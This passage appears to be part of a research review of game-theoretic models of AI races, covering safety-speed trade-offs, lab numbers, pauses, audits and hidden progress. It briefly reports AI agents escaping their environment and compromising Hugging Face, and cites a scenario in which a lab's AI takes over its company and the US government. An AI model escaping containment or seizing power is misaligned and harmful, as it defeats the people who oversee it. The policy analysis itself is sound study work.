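| Technology gap's own growth, λ₁ | −0.30 to 0.50 | Lower end from how quickly research becomes obsolete; upper end from estimates of a software explosion and further assumptions |
| Deployment gap's own growth, λ₂ | −0.36 to −0.09 | Extrapolated from the spread of smartphones |
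| Hardware gap's own growth, λ₃ | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centers |
| Learning from deployment, β | 0 to 1 | Assumed |
| Effect of better AI on deployment, ρ | 0 to 1 | Assumed |
| Strength of hardware limits, τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | Assumed |
| Reinvestment in hardware, μ | 0.003 to 0.10 | Lower end from current cloud spending; upper end assumes a wartime effort |
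| Productivity of AI compared with a human worker | 1 to 16 times | Assumed |
| Initial advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | Assumed |
| Capital's share of income | 0.3 | Economic data |
| Depreciation of capital | 0.07 to 0.12 | Economic data |

The initial advantages last for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before they fade, and Sytsma assumes those lengths too.

The gaps widened in about 79 percent of the simulations. In about half of all simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other simulations with widening gaps, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average.

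The 79 percent mostly reflects the choice of ranges. Five-eighths of the range for λ₁ is positive, and with the other ranges in the table, a positive λ₁ makes the gaps grow whether or not hardware is scarce. So about 62 percent of the simulations were bound to diverge. The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Their midpoints give a product of 0.25, while λ₁·λ₂ is at most 0.11 when both are negative. With plentiful hardware, a typical draw therefore diverges even without self-improving research.

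Faster copying could reverse that. In Gan's example, copying closes 13 percent of the gap in a month, equivalent to a λ₁ of about −1.6 a year. With that value and a λ₂ of −0.2, the forces that close the gaps have a strength of 0.32, enough to outweigh a β and ρ of 0.5 each. Gan's figure is based on a guess, and it describes copying a rival's models, which is only part of matching another economy's technology. But Sytsma's range stops at −0.30, and at that rate closing half of a gap takes more than two years, which seems slow for frontier AI.

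The upper end of the range for λ₁ is also shaky. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumes that automation quadruples this rate for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. These assumptions give 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But an economy that grows faster by a constant 0.5 a year adds 0.5 to the gap every year, regardless of the gap's size. Using the same number for λ₁ makes the annual addition rise with the gap, which is a much stronger assumption. A constant advantage of 0.5 a year would still produce a hundredfold difference in technology in about nine years, but only if the follower never automated its own research.

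Even with generous assumptions about learning, an economy in the simulations rarely gained a hundredfold income lead unless its AI improved itself. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached such a gap, 1,942 had self-improving research. Another 80 got there mainly through reinvestment in hardware, and only two through learning from deployment alone, partly because a leader that expands its use of AI soon runs short of hardware. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations without self-improving research, only around 5 percent reached that gap.

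The route also affects what a follower can do. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricted the leader's access to hardware and slowed its research, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. A medium-strength version prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-improving research, but in only 6 percent of the cases with it. The measures worked better when they started before the gap reached fivefold.

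The model fits countries better than labs. A country that falls behind has less income to invest, while a lab that falls behind can raise money from investors or a parent company. A lab's customers may also be able to switch to a rival, which would weaken its lead in deployment. Because copying closes the same share of a gap whatever its size, nothing in the equations slows a gap's growth once it starts. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, some of the gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead be very large but finite.

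### Is one stage enough for power?

People who argue for racing usually assume that whoever first reaches a certain level of AI gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. That is a stronger claim than Sytsma's. He doesn't claim that a much richer country could force others to obey it, which depends on armies, deterrence and political choices that aren't in his model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any such level exists. They number the levels of capability and ask whether AI at level N would dominate AI at level N − 1. Very advanced AI might well overwhelm a country that had only today's AI, but it might not overwhelm a rival one step behind. Perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 even if no single step were decisive. For example, if each level made a country 20 percent stronger, a 15-level lead would make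 it about 15 times as strong as its rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that getting 15 levels ahead would be hard because the laggard can respond. The laggard might steal the leader's model. Most estimates put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level can stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. The thief would still need the skill to use and improve what it stole. A country that feared domination might also sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centers. They accept that better defenses could defeat some of these responses, and that nobody knows how far a threatened country would go.

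One objection is that an intelligence explosion could carry the leader through many levels before its rival had time to react. They reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no human group would have the advantage. That is a good reason not to want to win such a race, but a weaker reason to expect the race to stay close, because the leader's AI could still be far ahead of everyone else's even if the leader had lost control of it.

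The number of stages between the rivals depends on the time lag between them. Suppose a stage now takes six months and the follower is one stage behind. If research becomes ten times as fast and the lag stays at six months, the follower is ten stages behind, and the argument about neighboring levels no longer applies. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 18 days, the follower is still one stage behind. People who disagree about whether a small lead could be decisive may therefore be disagreeing about how fast ideas leak.

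Even a ten-stage lead has to last long enough for someone to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and that robots aren't yet good enough to build them quickly. A chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, according to Sytsma's sources. Unless AI greatly sped up construction, rivals six months behind would have the leader's technology long before the leader had built a new arsenal. Software could matter sooner, for example if it let the leader disable an enemy's nuclear forces or break into its computer networks. In *AI 2027*, the industrial explosion comes a year after the intelligence explosion. China is only a few months behind the United States, and in both endings the two countries make a deal instead of one conquering the other.

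A lab would also have to contend with its own government's army. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but found this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the US government from within rather than fighting it. The company would use lobbying and activism strengthened by its technology, usually after its own AI had taken over the company. A lead of a few months might be enough for that, but none of these models can be used to estimate how much better at persuasion the leader's AI would have to be.

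## How the prize and the number of labs set the pace

Labs that believe a decisive lead is possible may race hard for it even if it isn't. Each lab's pace then depends on how much it gains by arriving earlier, how many rivals it has, and how much of the danger it counts as its own. Most models of this problem treat the race as a single step, in which a lab can go faster by taking more risk.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

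*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and C and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

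Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/C. Winning is worth s·e more than losing to a rival, so the cut brings in ε·s·e/C. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

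s = C/(e·n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With C = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 percent of the time. Nobody gains from the cuts, because every team makes the same one and each still wins a fifth of the races. If enmity falls to 0.5, the five teams raise their safety to 0.8.

Knowing more about capabilities makes a disaster more likely. With C = 2 and e = 1, the probabilities are:

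| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it must cut safety until the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level is its lead over that team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it has to take more risk when the second team is close behind.

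Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between those that remain. They found that extra teams can make the race safer in one case, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With C = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

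The model has no clock. It predicts how careful the winner will be but not how soon it will finish.

### More firms with the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models when AGI arrives. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. For example, if two firms with 50 units each put 60 percent into speed, 40 units in total go to safety. If four firms with 25 units each put 80 percent into speed, the industry still has 100 units, but only 20 go to safety.

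They also identify a critical market size, the number of firms above which reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for the firm that does it. A simplified calculation shows where such a cutoff comes from. Let W be what the winner gains if AGI goes well, D what every firm loses in a catastrophe, and d the probability of catastrophe. The winner's expected payoff is

(1 − d)·W − d·D,

which is negative once d exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 20 percent. If d were 12 percent with two firms, 17 percent with three and 23 percent with four, three firms would still expect to gain from AGI and four would not.

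The four firms would race anyway. A firm that lets an equally careless rival win expects −d·D, which is worse than winning by (1 − d)·W. Leaving the race doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that someone else causes, so it may as well take part and hope to win, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026). She and her co-authors use this to explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep investing. A rule that binds every company would relieve the pressure on each to race.

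Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting everyone's computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers subsidizing a single firm. With a large enough subsidy, the firm can both win and be as safe as the government likes, much like the team with a long lead in *Racing to the Precipice*. But the government would be creating a winner to avoid a race, and it would have to pick the right firm.

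### Three labs and one commercial prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the danger and the prize in calendar time. Its labs go through what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They start at the same time with equal amounts of compute, which double every six months. Each lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, a share x for capability research, and the rest to serve customers. It chooses x once for the whole period.

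With half its compute in capability research, a lab takes 18 months to cross. For other shares, the number of months T follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x).

Halving the share of compute that a lab puts into research delays arrival by only four months, because a slower lab reaches the later levels with more chips. A lab that puts only 0.06 percent into research still arrives in 69 months, by which time its compute has grown nearly 3,000-fold.

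The catastrophe hazard comes partly from AI systems already in use and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts later hazard by 64 percent. A slower lab has done more safety research by the time it reaches each level, but it is also exposed to the hazard at that level for longer. In Gan's main case, the extra research lowers the total hazard more than the longer exposure raises it. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period. Gan sets this probability at 75 percent when labs race at full speed, based on the AI Futures Project's judgment.

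A catastrophe wipes out every lab, whichever one causes it. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth W. With N labs, the prize makes up a share

p = W/(W + N·B)

of everything at stake. Gan assumes three labs and a prize of 3B, so p is one half.

The labs' arrival dates determine their chances of winning the prize. If lab i arrives after Tᵢ months, its chance is

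qᵢ = e^(−k·Tᵢ) / (e^(−k·T₁) + … + e^(−k·T_N)).

Economists call this a logit contest, and k is the contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k. At k = 0 the prize is a lottery that ignores arrival dates. With two rivals that arrive together, the first lab's chances are:

| Contest sensitivity, k, per month | One month ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
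| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.075 (Gan's value) | 35% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Only the last row is winner-take-all in the sense that a small lead decides the race. At Gan's value, a one-month lead adds two percentage points.

### When a lab stops speeding up

Let V, the "value of a month", be how much cumulative hazard falls if all the labs take one month longer. We find the racing speed by asking what one lab gains and loses if it arrives a month sooner while its rivals keep their pace.

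**Less waiting.** With a monthly discount rate r, the lab's payoff rises by a proportion r.

When the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning. The logit formula implies that a month's head start raises a lab's chance by about k·(1/N)·(1 − 1/N), or k(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize W and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, W/N + B, gives a proportional gain in expected payoff of k(N − 1)p/N.

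Each lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so one lab's extra speed adds V/N. Its expected payoff falls by the same proportion.

The lab stops speeding up when the loss equals the two gains:

V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N, or V = Nr + k(N − 1)p.

With r at 0.25 percent a month and the other values above, the right side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent. A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if a month's delay by the whole industry would lower cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

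If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, all labs arrive together, so speed no longer affects who wins the prize. Whoever sets the rule also counts all of the hazard. The condition then becomes V = r, or 0.25 percent a month. Racing labs demand 33 times that much safety in return for a month's delay. In the main case, V is higher when labs do more research, so a higher threshold means a faster race.

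| Case | Research share | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, half the contest sensitivity | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, double the contest sensitivity | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
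| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Labs can't go above 95 percent because safety research takes the other 5.

How much of the danger we attribute to the contest depends on whether we remove the contest first or first make labs count all the hazard they add. Removing the contest first, as in the lottery row, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would achieve. If each lab instead counted all the hazard it adds but still competed for the prize, it would use 3.1 percent of its compute for research and the risk would be 33 percent. Replacing the contest with a common rule would then remove only another 27 points. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will respond three times as strongly to any reward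 for speed.

Sharing the prize has the same effect as lowering the sensitivity, because the condition depends only on the product of k and p. If the prize were a quarter of what is at stake instead of half, the risk would fall to 49 percent, as it does when k is halved. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies agreements in which firms promise in advance to share their winnings. In theory, such an agreement can often restore full safety and leave every firm better off, if no firm has yet taken a clear lead.

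### Would merging labs slow the race?

Cutting the number of labs from three to two slows Gan's race about as much as halving the contest sensitivity. The threshold falls from 8.3 to 5.0 percent a month because each remaining lab accounts for half of the hazard instead of a third and has only one rival to take the prize from.

Much of this effect comes from Gan's assumption that, at a given speed, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous however many labs it has. When there are more labs, each one therefore causes, and takes into account, a smaller share of the total danger. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the threshold is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 8.0 percent with four. A merger would then barely slow the remaining labs, though it would still remove one source of danger. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, total risk rises with the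 number of labs under both assumptions.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) judged mergers less favorably than in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which he co-wrote a year later. In his 2025 model, labs choose how few restrictions to put on their AI. An AI with fewer restrictions competes better for the prize, but a catastrophe follows if the least restricted AI passes an unknown threshold. No lab gains by restricting its AI more than the least restrictive lab does, because the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted AI. All the labs therefore settle on the same level of restriction, and the lab that most wants to win determines which levels can last.

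At that common level, a lab that loosens its restrictions further is responsible for all the danger it adds, however many rivals it has. Extra labs then make it less tempting to go further, since a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. If W is the prize and B what a lab would lose in a catastrophe even if it didn't win, the temptation is proportional to

(N − 1)·W / [N·(W + N·B)].

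The same expression appears in Gan's condition when each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. The expression is largest near N = 1 + √(1 + W/B). If the prize W is small compared with B, the worst number of labs is two. The worst number is three at Gan's value of W = 3B and four at W = 8B. So if the labs fear catastrophe much more than they want the prize, a merger that reduces their number from three to two could make the remaining labs more reckless.

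The disagreement is therefore partly about whether labs in a crowded field feel less responsible for the danger they add, and partly about resources. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, while Gan gives every lab the same compute however many there are. A real merger would pool two labs' chips. By Gan's square-root rule, the merged lab would do research 41 percent faster and get through the period in about 14 months instead of 18 if it kept the same research share. It might slow down because it would be ahead of its remaining rival, but Gan's formula assumes equal labs, so it can't be used to predict this.

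Merging all the labs into one would remove the race. With N = 1, the racing condition becomes V = r, the same as under a common rule. The pace would slow, but the merged lab would have a monopoly from the start.

### Why publishing everything removes the race

Gan's labs would also slow to the pace of a common rule if they published all their capability findings immediately. More research by one lab would then make every lab arrive sooner, so that lab's odds of winning the prize would stay at 1/N and the term k(N − 1)p would disappear.

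Publication also changes how a lab weighs the danger. With separate frontiers, a lab gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard. With a shared frontier, one lab's extra research has only 1/N of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard. The fractions cancel, so the lab stops where V = r.

This argument for openness is unusual, since people who worry about AI safety often fear that publication spreads dangerous capabilities. It also depends on labs publishing everything immediately. A lab that publishes its findings late has a head start until then, and research that it never publishes gives it a reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* would gain from this kind of openness, so a country worried about its lead would have a reason to oppose it.

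### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement that addresses safety but not speed. Five American frontier labs and the chip company Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sees it as formal self-regulation. President Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent advocate of slower development, signed it but described it as only "a start".

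Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. It contains no penalties and no limit on research, so N, r, k and p all stay the same. It could lower the risk by making labs devote more compute to safety, but they would offset part of the improvement by going faster. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the old speed, but only to 66 percent once the labs had sped up.

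A promise by one lab to slow down wouldn't achieve much either. If it cut its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would be 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, because rivals in their model respond to a credible promise by slowing down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small cut depends on the size of the prize. Rivals slow down if W/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. In Gan's main case the two are equal, so rivals don't react to a small cut.

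The conclusion about the accord follows largely from how the model represents it. Gan treats audits as a way to increase safety effort and the labs' speed as a separate choice. If an auditor could hold up a dangerous model until the lab had fixed it, an audit would also limit speed. The accord leaves that decision to the companies, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law. In December the White House added dates. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and standards for controls and board reviews are to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These steps make the promises more specific but still don't limit research.

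### A sensitivity chosen to fit the speed

To set the contest sensitivity, k, Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research and calculated that V at that speed is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting and the shared hazard can explain 0.75 percent, so the contest must account for the other 7.5 percent. This determines only the product of k and p, the prize as a share of what is at stake. Gan got a k of 0.075 by also assuming that p is one half. If p were one quarter, k would have to be 0.15 to produce the same speed.

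The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the full-speed probability of catastrophe from 75 to 25 percent, V falls to 1.7 percent, and the condition gives a k of about 0.01. At that k, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 36 percent of the time, hardly more than in a lottery. Labs racing at exactly the same speed could therefore be competing for a prize that depends on arriving first either heavily or only slightly.

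If the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no positive sensitivity is consistent with a research share of 50 percent, because discounting and the hazard that each lab ignores would already push labs past that share. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff, as Gan's do. If the labs' leaders think the risk is about that low, the model can explain their speed without a commercial contest. The model shows how a winner-take-all prize would affect the pace of research, but a fast race isn't evidence that such a prize exists.

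### What happens when somebody gets ahead

In Gan's model, each lab has a fixed research share and the labs stay level throughout. The model has no random breakthroughs that could put a lab behind, and its labs can't respond to setbacks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms change speed at every moment and even stop, which allows strategies that Gan's model rules out. In the staged race with two labs, total effort falls when one lab gets ahead and falls further if the lead grows.

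Gan's payoffs suggest a different response at a sensitivity of 0.075. When three labs are level, arriving a month earlier improves each lab's odds of winning the prize, which raises its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. When one lab is a year ahead, the gain is 2.1 percent for the leader and 2.3 percent for each rival. Every lab then has slightly less reason to hurry than when they are level, and the leader's incentive weakens more than the followers' because the followers still have a fair chance.

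At a sensitivity of 0.5, a year's lead would cut the gain from speed by at least about 98 percent for every lab. The leader would be almost certain to win the prize, and the discouragement effect would return in full. A prize that nearly always goes to the first lab to arrive therefore makes labs race hardest while they are level, but also gives them the most reason to slow down once one is clearly ahead. The timing of that slowdown could matter a great deal for safety, since Gan puts three-quarters of the full-speed hazard in the last three months of the race.

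## Labs that can stop: monitoring, hidden progress and the length of the race

In Gan's model, labs choose one speed at the start and keep it, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. The heads of real labs talk as if their rivals' responses were the main obstacle to slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he replied, "I think so."

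Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as agreeing: "I would prefer that." But according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, the two remarks came from separate panels, and Amodei was responding to Hassabis's milder suggestion that "a slightly slower pace" might be good. Amodei added that a deal in which "they slow down and we slow down" would be very difficult to enforce. His fuller answer, quoted in Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, uses "they" for geopolitical adversaries, not rival labs. So Hassabis favored a joint pause, Amodei favored somewhat slower progress, and both said they couldn't do it alone.

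### How far two equal firms will go

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same constant speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The catastrophe hazard depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and a catastrophe ends both firms' profits. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so both firms remain exposed until both have stopped.

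Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. Continuing for another month would raise all the firm's later profits by 3 percent, but it might also cause a catastrophe that wipes them out. The firm should continue if the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent and stop if it is 4 percent.

This rule sets an upper and a lower limit on how far the race goes. The upper limit is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to advance no further. The lower limit is the point at which a monopolist, a firm whose rival never left the start, would stop.

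Neither firm passes the ceiling, because at that point continuing isn't worth the risk even if the rival stands still. Suppose both firms reach it. If A stops, B faces a rival that is standing still, so B stops too and the danger ends. If A continues, the best it can hope for is that B stands still, which isn't enough to justify the risk, so A stops. The argument also works for more than two firms, as long as each can see the others stop.

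The floor holds because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a stronger rival never reduces a firm's percentage gain from further progress. The last firm still running therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would have. This assumption rules out firms that lose interest as they fall behind, which happens in many races with a finish line.

In one of their examples, the market available to a firm grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as it develops its technology, and the firm's share depends on how far ahead it is. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. If γ is the contest sensitivity, here the effect of a lead on market share, the ceiling comes at the time t when

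0.3 + γ/2 = 0.2·e^(0.4t).

| Contest sensitivity, γ | Market share with a one-year lead | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of catastrophe by the floor | Chance by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6 years | 4.7 years | 36% | 94% |

In every row, the firms would do best to stop together after one year. Level firms always split the market evenly, so they gain nothing jointly from rivalry. But with a sensitivity of 1, each would continue if the other stopped before 3.5 years. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this case, both run to the ceiling.

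For two and a half years, then, both firms would welcome a binding agreement to stop but would break a voluntary one. We should expect a firm anywhere in that period to give an answer like Hassabis's. It suggests that he would accept a joint pause, but not that his lab would stop just because the others had.

### When a stop takes time to notice

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. If the news arrives after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses ground during that delay to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues.

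Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 1 a year and a discount rate of 10 percent. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The hazard exceeds what a firm gains by continuing, so each wants to stop if the other does. A firm's payoff is worth 10 years of current profit if both stop, 1.18 years if both race forever, and 0.74 years if it stops and its rival never notices.

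If the average delay is longer than 15 years, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until catastrophe strikes, though stopping together is also an equilibrium. The limit is this long, even though a catastrophe is expected in about one year, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. With a 15-year delay, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of noticing in time, but that is enough to justify stopping first. With a hazard of 0.6 a year, the limit falls to seven years. In this example, a delay of a few months therefore shouldn't deter a firm that trusts its rival to follow.

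When detection is fast, the temptation is instead to let the rival stop first. If news takes a month on average, the firm that stops second gains about half a year's profit over the one that stops first. But while both hold out, they lose value at a rate of almost seven years' profit per year, so holding out is worthwhile only if the rival is likely to give in within about a month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends the race, and the expected overshoot past the ceiling is of the same order as the average delay. Their proof requires that a rival's progress keeps hurting profits however far the race has gone.

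### Three zones of trust

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this view of China in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by assuming that each firm is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops.

In the same example with an average delay of two years, the firms might agree on a date to stop. A firm could then keep running past that date until it sees that its rival has stopped. Against a rational rival, stopping on time is worth 10 years' profit and waiting to check is worth 5.5. Against a crazy rival, stopping on time costs the firm 0.44 years' profit compared with racing on. Stopping on time is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival is rational is at least 9 percent.

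Stopping first, without an agreed date, takes more trust. If the rival is rational, the firm gets 3.2 years' profit instead of the 1.18 from racing, but if the rival is crazy, the firm again loses 0.44 years' profit. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is rational is at least 17 percent.

Below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe. Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17 percent, they are unlikely to race forever. If each firm gives its rival a 50 percent chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4 percent.

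Faster detection can make firms less likely to stop before it makes them more likely to, because it makes waiting to check whether the rival has stopped more attractive. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8 percent. If the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 years, the firms can still stop on an agreed date. If it is between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race. If it is less than 7 months, the rival responds so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile.

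The trust required is low in this example only because racing is so dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, firms with a two-year delay race forever whenever they put the chance below 38 percent. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous therefore needs more confidence in a rival before stopping makes sense, even if they are just as worried about detection.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

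Few labs would consider stopping for good. After OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios, but released its GPT-6 Astra model the following month. In July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement calling for tools to "pace" AI development, though the statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development on September 12.

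*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, fits this proposal better. Each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum, pause, and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Danger arises only if the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, so firms that keep pace with safety research can continue forever without risk.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this, racing is better even for the two firms jointly, and they can't sustain restraint. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down for a while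 even if its rival always races, so constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between these values, both racing and restraint are equilibria.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4. If the hazard is below 0.05 a year, racing is the only one of these two outcomes that can last. Constant racing breaks down if the hazard is above 0.25 a year. Between those values, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Faster safety research favors restraint, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with that research.

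### How hidden progress becomes a lead

All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress, but labs can see only what their rivals release or disclose. For example, within a week of releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay L between building a model and deploying it. A rival sees the model only when it is deployed. If one firm secretly runs at full speed while the other keeps pace with safety, it gains a lead of

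(1 − g)·L

before its rival can notice. With g at 0.5 and a six-month delay, this is three months of full-speed progress. The rival then races too, but both have the same top speed, so it never catches up. With β at 0.4, the cheating firm's profits are about 10 percent higher from then on than if its rival had responded immediately.

A longer delay therefore makes cheating more rewarding without making the punishment any worse. Using the same values and a discount rate of 20 percent, their condition gives the longest delay at which firms can sustain restraint:

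| Hazard when AI is ahead of safety, per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 4 months |
| 0.07 | 8 months |
| 0.10 | 20 months |
| 0.15 | 3.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

Hidden progress matters most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint, because a few extra months of secrecy can then undo an agreement that would otherwise hold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten that period by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, track their internal models.

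The main weakness is the assumption that a hidden model does no harm until its developer deploys it. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from development, and Gan assigns part of it to training. If internal models are dangerous, secret racing puts the cheating firm at risk sooner. This reduces its reward for cheating, but a catastrophe could then come before anyone else knows about the race.

### If second place is worth nothing

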